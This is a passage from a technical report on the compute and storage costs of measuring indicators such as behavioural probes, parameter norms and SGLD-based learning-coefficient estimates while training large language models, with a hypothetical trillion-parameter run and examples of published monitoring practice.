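Behavioural changes can leave more time to respond. OLMo 3 32B processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 47 days, or 117 billion per day. The collapse in answer+1 lasted less than 40 billion tokens, or about eight hours. Scoring prepared answers takes minutes at most, so a developer who measured every few hours could notice such a collapse in time to save extra checkpoints.

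### Sharded parameters and storage

Large models don't fit on a single GPU, so developers shard them, splitting the parameters across many GPUs. Some indicators are easy to compute from the pieces. For example, each GPU can add up the squares of its own parameters, and the sum of these totals is the squared norm of all the parameters. Spectral Alignment is harder to compute because it needs the direction that a whole weight matrix amplifies most, which can't be found from any single piece. The GPUs have to assemble the full matrix or exchange intermediate results.

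In SGLD, each shard needs its own random noise, but GPUs that hold copies of the same shard must add identical noise. Otherwise the copies diverge and no longer represent a single model. Moving a checkpoint to a smaller group of spare machines may also require dividing the parameters differently.

A checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B takes about 14 GB with 16-bit parameters, so 154 of them take 2.1 TB. To resume training, developers also need the optimiser's running averages and usually a more precise copy of the parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint takes 83 GB, and 154 take 13 TB. Most indicators need only the 16-bit parameters. The one-step experiment by Wen and colleagues also needed the optimiser's running averages, so developers who want to investigate a sudden change should keep at least a few full checkpoints around it.

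### A hypothetical frontier run

Since the parameter count cancels, a measurement of fixed size takes a smaller share of a longer run. The following example is invented and doesn't describe any particular model. It assumes that:

- the model has one trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token
- training covers 30 trillion tokens in one million steps of 30 million tokens
- the run uses 50,000 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second
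- developers take 1,000 readings, one every 1,000 steps
- each LLC estimate uses 26.2 million tokens, and the GPUs sampling it are as slow per operation as the H200 was on Pythia-6.9B
- four chains of 100 updates are still enough

The run would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 104 days. Measuring the loss on one million tokens 1,000 times would add about 0.001% to the compute. Each LLC estimate would take about 500 GPU-hours, so 1,000 of them would take half a million, or 0.4% of the run. That is a small addition, but each estimate needs four sets of numbers that total 16 TB, and holding them would require at least 114 H200s. On 160 GPUs, an estimate would take a little over three hours, but the next measurement would be due after two and a half.

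The last assumption matters most. The LLC estimates would take about 5% of the run's compute if the number of updates had to grow with the square root of the parameter count, and almost 60% if it had to grow in proportion to the parameter count.

Existing studies don't settle which case applies. Urdshals and colleagues used 200 updates per chain for models below one billion parameters and 100 for the larger ones. They also used much smaller step sizes, but preconditioning changes the effective size of each step, so these settings alone don't prove that the longer calculation was necessary. A direct test would extend the chains on several model sizes until the estimates stopped changing.

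*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied SGLD to a somewhat larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. So sampling is feasible at that size, but one trillion parameters is more than 100 times larger.

The size of the training set is less of a concern. Furman and Lau found that sampling with small batches became much faster than using the full dataset as the dataset grew. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) derive a rough threshold for this advantage. When batches are a small fraction of the data, SGLD needs less computation than the full-data method from around 1/ε data points, where ε is the target error. For an error of 0.001, that is on the order of 1,000 data points, far fewer than in any pretraining dataset. The threshold does not show how many more updates a larger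 model needs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the operation count depends on the parameters active for each token, but the sampler has to store and perturb all the parameters. If a router chose eight of 256 experts equally often, each expert would receive only about 2,000 tokens from a batch of 65,536. The gradients for individual experts would be noisier, so the sampler might need larger batches.

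### What developers have published

Developers of open models have described several measurements they make during training, such as validation losses for OLMo 3 and loss spikes and gradient norms for the K2 models. All of these take little compute.

Developers also use indicators to control training. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the Kimi team at Moonshot AI found that the largest attention scores were growing explosively. The team introduced a correction called QK-Clip, which scales down the relevant weights when these scores become too large. The training step already computes the scores, so monitoring them requires no separate evaluation.

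Liu and colleagues describe estimating benchmark scores from a subset of questions as common practice in industry. They compared this method with their submodel probe, giving both the same total compute over 50 evaluations, which limited the subset to 2% of the questions. On MMLU, the subset's accuracy differed from the full result by 3.2 percentage points, and the probe's prediction differed from it by 1.6.
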